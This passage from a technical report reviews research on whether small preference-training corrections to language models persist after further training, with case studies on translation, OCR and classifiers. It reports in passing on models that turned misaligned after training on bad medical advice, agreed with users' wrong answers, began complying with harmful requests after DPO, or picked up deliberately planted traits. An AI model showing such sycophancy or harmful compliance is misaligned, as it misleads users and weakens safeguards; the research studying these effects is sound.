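Many individual pairs changed in ways the averages don't show. When harmlessness training followed helpfulness training on PKU-SafeRLHF, the average helpfulness margin doubled while fewer pairs had a positive one, so a minority must have gained a lot. Bhandari and colleagues also compared pairs one by one, using the average log probability per token. After harmlessness training on HH-RLHF, 39.3% of the helpfulness pairs had improved, and the pairs with the highest margins had lost the most. On UltraFeedback, the pairs with the highest margins gained the most. Evaluators should therefore compare results question by question after further training, as they should after a change of template.

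Bhandari and colleagues scored fixed responses instead of having the models write their own, so the results can't show whether users would have noticed a change. They used one model, one random seed and only LoRA. Most of the datasets were larger than the small ones this report covers, with 7,000 training pairs per objective for UltraFeedback and up to 9,000 for HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF. Only HelpSteer2 is small, with 2,229 pairs for verbosity and 1,878 for coherence. The two rounds of training were also about equal in size, whereas a developer might follow 500 correction pairs with 20,000 examples of something else.

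### Gradients at right angles

One possible cause of the losses is that the two objectives push the parameters in opposite directions. When training takes a small step of size η to reduce the new loss, the old loss changes by approximately

$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \approx -\eta\, \lVert g_{\text{old}} \rVert\, \lVert g_{\text{new}} \rVert \cos\theta$$

where the two $g$ terms are the gradients of the old and new losses and θ is the angle between them. A cosine of −1 means that each step undoes the old training as directly as possible, and a cosine of +1 means that it helps. At zero, the gradients are orthogonal, or at right angles, and a small step has almost no effect on the old loss.

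Bhandari and colleagues measured this cosine five to eight times during each second round. The averages ranged from −0.007 to +0.028, or angles between 88.4° and 90.4°. They conclude that direct opposition was probably not the main cause of forgetting. They suggest indirect causes, such as gradual drift or the absence of the old data, but call the evidence only suggestive.

The measurement may not be sensitive enough to support even that conclusion. On UltraFeedback, training on either objective greatly improved the other, yet the cosines were +0.004 and −0.001, much like those on HH-RLHF. If the cosine is about the same whether training on one objective helps or harms the other, it can't rule out opposition between them. Noise may be part of the reason, because each gradient comes from a small batch, and the peculiarities of those pairs can hide a weak direction that the whole dataset shares.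 A slight opposition could still add up over the 281 updates of an HH-RLHF round.

Bhandari and colleagues also found that the second round moved the LoRA adapter at right angles to its position after the first. This is even weaker evidence. LoRA starts one of its two matrices from random numbers, and with the usual settings an untrained adapter of this shape has a length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) of about 48.9. After the first round, the adapters measured 48.8 to 49.4, so most of that length was probably left over from the random start. The researchers treat this test as supporting evidence.

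Whatever the cause, the reference model did not prevent the loss. In the second round, DPO keeps the model close to its state after the first round only on the second round's prompts, so it does not penalise changes on prompts that appear only in the earlier set.

### A pull towards earlier behaviour

Later training may do more than disturb a correction at random. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that it tends to return a model to the behaviour it learned in pretraining, a property they call elasticity. Their theory treats a language model as a way of compressing its training data, since a model that predicts a text well can also encode it in fewer bits. A model of limited size compresses the whole collection best by giving priority to the largest dataset. When a little new data arrives, they derive that the model's fit to each older dataset worsens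 in inverse proportion to that dataset's size:

$$|D_1|\, \Delta \mathrm{KL}_1 \approx |D_2|\, \Delta \mathrm{KL}_2$$

Here $|D|$ is the size of a dataset and $\Delta \mathrm{KL}$ is the increase in the divergence between the model's outputs and that dataset. If the pretraining data is a million times larger than the preference data, the fit to the preference data worsens a million times as much as the fit to the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the weaker spring stretches further under the same force.

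The derivation applies to a model trained on all the data together, but developers train in stages with different learning rates and losses. It also assumes that the new dataset is much smaller than either old dataset. That assumption fails when a developer trains on 500 preference pairs and then on several thousand new examples.

In the first of two tests of this idea, Ji and colleagues saved a model at three points during SFT and collected each version's responses to new prompts. Training a later version on an earlier version's responses gave a lower loss than training the earlier version on the later one's, in all 27 comparisons across three Llama models and three datasets. They take this as evidence that models return to earlier behaviour more easily than they leave it. However, the two kinds of training use different texts, so the loss may be lower only because the earlier versions'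 responses are easier to predict.

Their other experiment is closer to the question of retention. They trained Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B to continue film reviews in a positive tone, using 1,000 to 10,000 positive reviews, and then trained them on 100 to 2,000 negative reviews. The models with the most positive training scored highest for positive tone at the start, but their scores fell fastest at first, then more slowly, and ended lower than the others. Safety training gave a similar pattern. The initial drop was faster in larger models and in versions of the small model TinyLlama with more pretraining. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends the theory from whole datasets to individual training examples.

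If the same held for wrong-task faults, adding preference pairs would not make a correction more durable. But the negative reviews were the exact opposite of the earlier training, whereas most of an editing assistant's later training would concern something else. The model also tends to revert towards the behaviour in its largest dataset, which need not favour the wrong task. If a narrow SFT dataset taught the assistant to answer questions, then by the same theory that habit should also be easy to disturb, because it too comes from a small dataset.

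OpenAI's 2026 work on beneficial-trait training suggests that some trained behaviour can be made more durable. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*, the researchers built realistic conversations that tested traits such as truthfulness, fairness and concern for human well-being. They mixed a small share of these into the model's ordinary reinforcement learning. The model improved on 44 of 53 independent benchmarks, and harmful fine-tuning eroded the traits less. The model remained just as responsive to helpful instructions.

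This seems to conflict with Ji and colleagues' finding that stronger training reverses faster, but the methods differ too much for a direct comparison. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, covered many subjects and trained the traits alongside other skills, so its result can't show that the effects of a few hundred DPO pairs, added at the end of training, would erode as slowly. The Decoder also gives no figure for how much slower the erosion was.

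### What DPO changes inside a model

Measurements inside models suggest why a correction might be easy to reverse. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied how DPO made GPT-2 medium, a model with 355 million parameters, write less toxic text. Each layer of the model contains thousands of small units called neurons, which read the hidden state and add to it. Leaving out the other parts of a layer, the update is

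$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \sum_i a(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

where $x$ is the hidden state. Neuron $i$ adds its output vector $v_i$ in an amount that depends on how well the state matches its input vector $k_i$. The function $a$ is close to zero when the match is poor, so most neurons contribute little to any one token.

To find neurons that promote toxic words, Lee and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that distinguished toxic comments from harmless ones with 94% accuracy using only the model's hidden states. They then searched for neurons whose output vectors pointed in the same direction as the probe. Subtracting one of these vectors from the hidden state reduced the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305, which confirmed that the direction affects the model's output.

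DPO on about 6,000 pairs reduced the toxicity score to 0.208 but hardly changed the toxic neurons' vectors or the rest of the model. The cosine similarity between the weights before and after training was above 0.99 throughout. Many tiny changes in earlier layers together shifted the hidden state so that it no longer matched the toxic neurons' input vectors. When Lee and colleagues made a handful of those neurons easier to activate, the toxicity score rose to 0.458, and the model still predicted ordinary text as well as before. They conclude that DPO bypassed the model's ability to produce toxic text without removing it.

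Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, repeated the analysis on four models and found that the toxic neurons account for only a small part of DPO's reduction in toxicity. They used activation patching, which copies activations from one version of a model into another to see how much of the behaviour carries over. They set selected neurons in the original model to their average activations after DPO. The table shows how much of the reduction this reproduced.

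| Model | 256 neurons closest to the toxic direction | Four groups of neurons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 23.9% | 121% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.1% | 85% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.5% | 94% |
| Mistral-7B | 16.5% | 117% |

The four groups contain the neurons whose changes moved the hidden state away from the toxic direction, which are 52–58% of the total. Some now push less towards toxic words, and others push harder against them. The remaining neurons moved the state slightly towards toxicity, so DPO's overall effect is the difference between two large, opposing sets of changes. The patching copied only the changes that reduce toxicity, so it is not surprising that it sometimes outdid DPO.

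Yang and colleagues correct the account of which neurons matter, but they also found that the neurons' output vectors barely changed. Their results still suggest that the model keeps its existing mechanisms and uses them differently.

### A thin layer over existing abilities

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, reach a similar view of ordinary fine-tuning. They worked mainly with small models that they had built or trained to do simple tasks, so they knew which abilities the models had beforehand. They fine-tuned one model that could count one letter in a string to count another, say "b" instead of "a". They planted a shortcut in the fine-tuning data by making the two counts differ by a fixed amount. If there are always three more b's than a's, the model can count the a's as before and add three.

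One study found that fine-tuning often adds a small transformation, called a wrapper, to an ability that stays intact. Removing a few weights or neurons often restored the old behaviour, and a probe could still read the old answer from the hidden states. Training on a little of the original data also revived the old ability within a few steps, and the same happened in language models trained on simple stories.

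The wrappers were usually confined to a small part of the model, whereas DPO's changes were spread widely. Lee and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that the difference comes from DPO's penalty for diverging from the reference model, which ordinary fine-tuning lacks.

If preference training likewise only changes which of the editing assistant's existing abilities a prompt activates, a little further training might reverse the change. Mathematics scores recovered quickly after SFT on unrelated chat answers, which fits this explanation.

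These measurements can't prove that a correction will fail. Lee and colleagues restored toxicity by adjusting neurons they had selected, and training on a new house style is unlikely to make the same changes by accident. A probe may also detect information that the model never uses when it writes. None of the studies looked at a model choosing between two tasks, which may work differently from avoiding offensive words.

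The size of an internal change is also a poor predictor of forgetting. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) tested this on a small image classifier in *RL's Razor*. Three measures of weight change accounted for between 34% and 58% of the variation in forgetting (R²), and two measures of activation change accounted for 52% and 55%. Forgetting occurred in some models that had changed little and was absent in some that had changed a great deal. So the tiny weight changes in the DPO studies do not show that DPO left other behaviour unchanged, or that its effects will fade.

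### Training that forgets less

A measure of the model's outputs predicted forgetting much better. Shenfeld and colleagues compared the fine-tuned model $\pi$ with the original $\pi_0$ on prompts from the new task, using the average divergence

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_0(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x)\right)\right]$$

This measure had an R² of 0.96 in the image classifier and 0.71 in language models. A developer can compute it during training without knowing which old abilities are at risk.

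In the language-model experiments, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct was trained on mathematics, chemistry questions or using software tools, then tested on six unrelated benchmarks. Scores on these benchmarks hardly changed as the new skill improved under reinforcement learning, but fell substantially under SFT, especially when the new skill was mathematics.

Shenfeld and colleagues explain the difference by the fact that many different behaviours can solve the same task. On-policy training tends to settle on one close to the starting model. Suppose the editing assistant rewrites 2% of questions, and training turns it into a model that always rewrites. If training keeps the proportions among its existing rewrites and makes each 50 times more likely, the divergence from the starting model is log 50, or 3.91. They prove that this is the smallest divergence possible for a model that always succeeds. Training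 it to give one particular rewrite, which it would have produced once in 10,000 attempts, gives a divergence of log 10,000, or 9.21. (This calculation uses $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$, the reverse of the measure above. The reverse form predicted forgetting nearly as well in the image classifier, with an R² of 0.93.)

On-policy reinforcement learning also lowers the probability of wrong answers, and this, rather than sampling from the current model, could explain why it causes less forgetting. The paper tested this by comparing four methods on the chemistry questions. Two methods sampled from the current model, and they caused similarly little forgetting even though one learned from both right and wrong answers and the other only from right ones. SFT caused more forgetting, and so did SimPO, a preference method that has no reference model and was trained on responses from outside sources.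 Including rejected responses therefore did not by itself protect against forgetting. DPO might do better than SimPO because it uses a reference model, but the experiment did not include DPO.

SFT can also preserve old abilities if its examples are close enough to what the model already does. In the image classifier, several labels counted as correct for each image, and the researchers worked out which mix of labels would change the model least. SFT on that mix caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did.

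*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) tests how fresh on-policy data needs to be. Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters were trained on instruction-following, general knowledge or arithmetic, and forgetting was measured as the average drop on other tasks, including two safety tests. SFT on correct answers sampled once from the starting model caused more forgetting than reinforcement learning with a similar gain on the new task. Sampling new answers at the start of each pass reduced the forgetting substantially. A lower learning rate also reduced it, but SFT then did not reach the same performance on the new task, even with more passes.

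They also used a simulation to explain why the starting model matters. Two bell curves represented the old knowledge and the new task, and they measured how much of each the model covered, from 0 to 1. When the model was a single curve that had to stretch or move, gaining 0.9 on the new task reduced coverage of the old knowledge by 0.64 with SFT and 0.70 with reinforcement learning. When the model had two curves, old coverage fell by 0.12 with SFT and very little with reinforcement learning, because reinforcement learning could move one curve and leave the other in place. A real language model, which already behaves in many different ways, is presumably closer to the second case.

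Both studies support sampling from the current model when correcting the editing assistant, as ACT and DITTO do, because this should disturb its other abilities less. They also suggest using on-policy data in any later training, to better preserve the correction. This is an extrapolation, since neither study tested whether a habit learned from a few hundred preference pairs survives further training.

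### Mixing preference pairs into later training

When later data has to come from elsewhere, a developer can add examples of the behaviour they want to keep. In the 2025 forum post *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues compared seven ways to do this. They trained Qwen3-8B on bad medical advice, which causes emergent misalignment, and tried to stop the effect from spreading beyond medicine. To protect the model's general behaviour, they had about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless responses, less than a quarter of the number of medical examples.

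Simply mixing these examples into the training data did not help, and general behaviour got slightly worse. Giving them more weight helped, but the model then learned less from the medical data. A more varied set of protective examples worked better. Two other methods gave the best compromises. One added a KL penalty on changes to the model's outputs for the protective prompts. The other ran DPO on pairs of good and bad responses during the medical training, with the total number of examples held equal.

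A commenter on the post was surprised that the KL penalty did so much better than mixing, since both reward the model for behaving as it should on the same prompts. The penalty may do better because it compares the model's probabilities for every token in the vocabulary with a reference model's, while an SFT example gives only one acceptable token at each step.

The training data in their second experiment had an ambiguity like the one in the editing assistant's 2,000 statements. They trained Gemma-2B to find greatest common divisors, using examples in which users sometimes proposed an answer and the model confirmed it. The proposed answers were always right, so the examples fit both checking the answer and simply agreeing with it. After training, the model was more likely to confirm wrong answers that it could have corrected, including some about capital cities and medicine.

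To prevent this, Azarbal and colleagues added protective examples, in which the model corrected a user about a capital city. The KL penalty again looked promising. The best result came from removing the part of each update that lay along the gradient for the protective examples, although the uncertainty was large even with six runs per method. In further tests, the model was stopped from agreeing with wrong answers about greatest common divisors only when the protective examples were also about greatest common divisors.

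The choice of protective examples also mattered in a simpler task. Gemma learned a rule that assigned colours to points depending on a trigger word, and the researchers then reversed the rule for words that name positive emotions. Accuracy for every other category of word fell to zero. Adding 20 examples with one word from another category usually restored accuracy for that word and little else. Examples with five words from a category restored more, and the recovery sometimes spread to other categories. Accuracy was hardest to recover for words that name negative emotions, perhaps because they are so close in meaning to the words for positive emotions.

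A developer who retrains the editing assistant should therefore keep its original preference pairs and run DPO on them alongside the new training. General examples of good behaviour may differ too much from the editing task to preserve the correction. If the new data teaches the assistant to answer legal queries, the retained pairs should include legal questions that it must rewrite rather than answer.

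## Reports from working systems

Developers of working systems rarely run controls like these. They usually report how one model behaved before and after a correction, which shows that the correction is feasible. This comparison seldom shows what caused the improvement, because developers introduce new data, extra training and sometimes a different base model at the same time. It also doesn't show how often such attempts fail, since a team that tries 500 pairs without success is unlikely to publish the result. Four reports give enough detail to examine. All concern open models, and only one describes a small preference set.

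### A translator with three faults

In *Improving LLMs for Machine Translation Using Synthetic Preference Data*, Vajda, Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja (2025) wanted to make GaMS-9B-Instruct, an open model for Slovene, reliable enough to translate large collections of English text. The model sometimes wrote in the wrong language, stopped partway through an article, or began with a label such as "Slovene translation:". They suspect that SFT caused the truncation, because the translation examples in the SFT data were all single sentences. Such examples fit both translating the whole text and giving a short translation, so they don't show which behaviour is wanted. The editing assistant's 2,000 statements were ambiguous in a similar way.

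GaMS and a second open model, EuroLLM-9B, translated roughly 100,000 English articles. Software then selected about 35,000 pairs without any human labelling.

| Target of the pair | How the software built it | Share of the set |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong language | A language classifier recognised only one translation as Slovene | 22% |
| Truncation | One translation was complete and the other less than half as long as the original | 3% |
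| Unwanted label | The rejected response was the chosen one with a label in front | 20% |
| Lower quality | Scores from COMET, a model that rates translations, differed by more than 0.05 | 55% |

After three passes of DPO with β = 0.1, output in the wrong language fell from 9.5% to 0.6% of unseen articles, and truncation fell from 3.5% to 0.2%. The tuned model did slightly better than EuroLLM, which had rates of 1% and 0.4% and had presumably written most of the chosen responses in the wrong-language pairs. The average COMET score of translations without these errors also rose, from 0.698 to 0.735.

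Vajda and colleagues claim fewer formatting errors, but they report error rates only for language and truncation, which leaves about 7,000 label pairs with no measured effect. This omission is unfortunate because the two responses in each of these pairs differ only in the fault itself, making them a very clean contrast.

The evaluation also measured much the same errors that the software had used to build the pairs. If it kept the same length threshold, a translation that stopped after 55% of an article would have passed. The test articles came from the same sources as the training articles. On SloBench, a public test that uses single sentences from other kinds of text, one similarity score rose only from 0.8713 to 0.8726. Vajda and colleagues think this is because GaMS made fewer of these errors on short texts. They did not compare DPO with further SFT on the chosen translations, or test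 whether the correction holds under a different instruction.

### Repetition loops as rejected responses

A model that transcribes scanned documents can repeat a word or passage until it reaches its output limit. In *DharmaOCR*, Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) used DPO to reduce these loops in models for Brazilian Portuguese documents. Software can recognise a loop as easily as it can recognise the wrong language, although a loop is not a different task. *Investigating on RLHF methodology* (2024) describes an earlier use of the same idea in a chat model, with about 7,000 pairs.

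Four of the company's tuned models transcribed 23,726 pages. With the reference transcription, each page had five candidates and ten possible pairs. A larger model scored the candidates, and Cardoso and colleagues kept 49,170 pairs, with loops as the rejected responses wherever possible. Most pairs probably contained no loop. If the four models looped on 1–3% of pages, as most of the tuned models did in testing, they produced only about 1,000 to 3,000 loops in 95,000 transcriptions.

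The test set has 496 pages, so the published percentages correspond to small numbers of pages. The quality score averages two measures of overlap with the correct text.

| Model | Looping pages after SFT | Looping pages after DPO | Quality after SFT | Quality after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| olmOCR-2-7B | 5 | 2 or 3 | 0.928 | 0.927 |
| Nanonets-OCR2-3B | 8 | 1 | 0.917 | 0.921 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 8 | 5 | 0.904 | 0.906 |
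| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 16 | 7 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 80 | 20 | 0.640 | 0.654 |

(The paper gives two different rates for olmOCR after DPO.)

The headline reduction of 87.6% is the Nanonets model's drop from eight looping pages to one. A change that small could easily have been different on other pages, but all five models improved, and the total fell from 117 looping pages to about 35. The transcriptions came from only four models, so at least one model must have improved without being trained on any of its own loops. On-policy rejected responses, which helped ACT, were therefore not essential here.

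For Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the correction lowered quality. It also partly repaired damage from SFT, which had raised the number of looping pages from 3 to 16. After DPO, the finished system still copied parts of headers and footers into the main text, so Cardoso and colleagues added a separate program that removes more than 80% of these copies. They did not test whether more SFT on the chosen transcriptions would also have reduced the loops.

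*Typhoon OCR 2* (2026) gives a rare account of failed attempts at a similar repair. Its developers used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several sampled responses to the same prompt. Early runs sampled at a temperature of 1.0, which makes the model's choices fairly varied. Few samples ran to the output limit, so training had little to penalise, and repetition did not decrease when the model always picked its most likely token. Other settings differed between the runs, so temperature may not fully explain the result. Updating all the weights made training unstable.

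The sampling problem could affect DPO too. If a developer collects rejected responses from the editing assistant at a high temperature, but users get its most likely response, the preference pairs may contain few of the responses that users see.

### A few hundred pairs for a classifier

The smallest preference sets come from SemEval-2026, a language-processing competition. In *BITS Pilani at SemEval-2026 Task 9*, Gupta, Kumar and Sinha (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to decide whether an English social media post was polarised, for example because it vilified or dehumanised a group. The model writes a short structured explanation, then a label. After SFT it labelled too few posts as polarised, finding only 30 of the 59 polarised posts in the development set.

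Gupta and colleagues built pairs by sampling several responses to each post from the SFT model and matching correct ones with incorrect ones. After the competition, they used two prompts for each post, one encouraging each label, so that the responses would disagree more often. This gave 721 pairs, or 330 after they removed duplicates and filtered by length. They tested the resulting models on 1,452 posts, of which 533 were polarised.

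| Training | Macro F1 | Missed cases | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.780 | 158 | 137 |
| SFT, then DPO on 330 pairs | 0.789 | 132 | 155 |
| SFT, then DPO on 721 pairs | 0.764 | 64 | 274 |

With 330 preference pairs, the model missed 26 fewer polarised posts but raised 18 more false alarms, a net gain of eight correct labels. At least 44 labels changed. If each change were equally likely to help or harm, a net difference of eight or more in either direction would occur over a quarter of the time. The higher F1 is therefore weak evidence that training improved the model's classification, although the model clearly became more likely to label a post polarised.

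With 721 pairs, the model went much further in that direction. Gupta and colleagues attribute the lower F1 to noise in the unfiltered pairs, but noise should have increased both false positives and missed cases, and missed cases fell by half. Overshoot is a better explanation. As with the learning curves, the larger set may also have meant more training steps.

The 721-pair model misses 68 fewer cases than the 330-pair model but raises 119 more false alarms, so it is better only if a missed case is more than 1.75 times as harmful as a false alarm. Gupta and colleagues consider missed cases more harmful because a moderator can reverse a false alarm. When building pairs, they ranked false alarms above missed cases, but this rule can't have had any effect, because each post has only one true label and all its wrong responses are errors of the same kind. The mix of posts in the pairs is a more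 likely cause of the shift towards false alarms, and balancing that mix would be a more direct way to control it.

The form of the pairs also mattered. DPO on pairs with explanations raised macro F1 from 0.771 to 0.789 when SFT had taught the model to write explanations, but lowered it from 0.781 to 0.699 when SFT had taught the model to write only labels. A label-only model would rarely write the rejected explanations, so the squeezing effect may explain the drop.

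The version entered in the competition scored 0.789 on the 160 development posts but 0.766 on the test set. It came 52nd of 60, below the organisers' baseline of 0.780. A later version used a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model. Training it on 299 pairs raised its score from 0.810 to 0.816, after a search over nine values of β. Gupta and colleagues tried giving polarised posts more weight during SFT, without success, but they don't report trying the simplest alternative, lowering the probability threshold at which the SFT model labels a post as polarised. They also don't report tests with reworded prompts or after further training.

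### Tracing a side effect to its pairs

The Olmo models allow a more thorough test because their developer, the research institute Ai2, publishes the training data and intermediate versions. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) examined how DPO on 378,341 pairs changed OLMo 2 7B. After SFT, the model almost always refused certain harmful requests. After DPO, it complied 7.6% of the time when the prompt also contained a harmless formatting instruction, such as a word limit.

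No one had intended this. The pairs came from an automated process in which 20 models wrote responses and GPT-4o graded them. To find the pairs responsible, Xiao and Aranguri used a probe, here a direction in the model's hidden states that represents the change in behaviour:

1. They collected 150 prompts on which the SFT model refused and the DPO model complied.
2. They fed both responses to the SFT model and averaged its hidden states over each response. Subtracting the refusal's average from the other gave a vector for each prompt, and the mean of the 150 vectors was the probe, $v$.
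3. For each preference pair, they subtracted the rejected response's average from the chosen response's to get a vector $d$.
4. They ranked the pairs by the cosine similarity of $v$ and $d$.
5. They removed the highest-ranked pairs, or swapped their chosen and rejected responses, and repeated DPO from the SFT model.

If the similarity is high, training on the pair should push the model towards the new behaviour. The last step tests this prediction by retraining. The highest-ranked pairs tended to have a compliant response marked as chosen and a refusal marked as rejected.

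The table gives the percentage of harmful responses after retraining. For comparison, Xiao and Aranguri also picked pairs at random and had a judge model rank them by how much more toxic the chosen response was.

| Pairs changed | Removed at random | Removed by judge | Removed by probe | Swapped at random | Swapped by probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 6.8 | 3.5 | 5.1 | 7.7 | 6.4 |
| 12,000 | 8.2 | 3.9 | 3.3 | 5.2 | 6.3 |
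| 30,000 | 6.7 | 3.6 | 2.9 | 5.0 | 1.7 |

Removing the 3,000 pairs the judge ranked highest, or 0.8% of the data, cut the behaviour by more than half. A small share of the examples can therefore cause much of a side effect. In a set of 500 pairs, the same share would be four pairs, though this experiment doesn't show that four would be enough to have a similar effect.

The probe did best when more pairs were changed. Removing the pairs reduced the behaviour by 63%, and swapping them reduced it by 78%. But swapping 30,000 random pairs also reduced the behaviour by about a third, so the choice of pairs explains only part of the effect. Swapping lowered accuracy on school mathematics from 72.5% to about 68%, while removal did no clear harm. Removing every pair associated with four of the 20 source models reduced the behaviour even more, by up to 85%.

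*Probe-Based Data Attribution*, from Goodfire, the interpretability company where Aranguri works, reports that ranking all the pairs with a probe cost about $30, compared with $500 for the judge. The $30 excludes the cost of building the probe, for which the researchers generated about 3.2 million responses to find 150 suitable prompts. With only a few hundred pairs, reading them all is easier than using a probe.

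Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, look for side effects before training. They identify concepts in the model's hidden states that distinguish chosen responses from rejected ones, since DPO is likely to strengthen those concepts. They tried this on Dolci, a set of about 260,000 pairs used for Olmo 3. According to Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, the predictions matched what the model learned with an R² of 0.9. One result Ai2 describes is a greater willingness to write a very specific kind of crude fan fiction, which nobody would have thought to test for.

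To check the method against a known fault, Bhalla and colleagues rewrote the responses to 5% of the prompts to show an odd trait. They altered the SFT data as well as the preference pairs, to give the traits a reasonable starting probability. One trait, mentioning goblins, then appeared in about half of the model's responses to unrelated prompts. Filtering the data, inoculation prompting and two other interventions greatly reduced the planted traits, although filtering was less reliable for broad ones. The interventions worked less well on side effects that had not been planted. They only partly reduced invented web links and did not fully remove flattery in reply to nonsensical physics questions.

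Some habits may not come from identifiable examples. *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* reports that, in experiments on Olmo 3's SFT data, many behaviours reappeared even when the model trained only on coding or reasoning examples. The researchers' best guess is that SFT brings these behaviours out by putting the model into an assistant-like mode. The main exception was refusal, the behaviour that changed in OLMo 2. If the editing assistant answers questions because assistants generally do, its developer will find no bad examples to remove and will have to add pairs that contrast rewriting with answering.

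### The end of OpenAI's fine-tuning service

Developers who want to correct a commercial model in this way are losing one of the main services for doing so. On 7 May 2026, OpenAI announced that it was winding down its fine-tuning platform and closed it to new users. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, since 2 July 2026 only organisations that had used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days have been able to start training jobs, and they will lose access to training on 6 January 2027. But according to a customer email quoted in *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a thread on the company's forum, jobs can run "through" that date, so it is safer to finish before it.

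Fine-tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires their base models, but after January a customer who finds a new fault will be able to change the prompt but not train the model again. The customer can still use the preference pairs to train an open model. The rejected responses would then be off-policy, so the customer should first check which of the old mistakes the new model makes and sample fresh examples of those.
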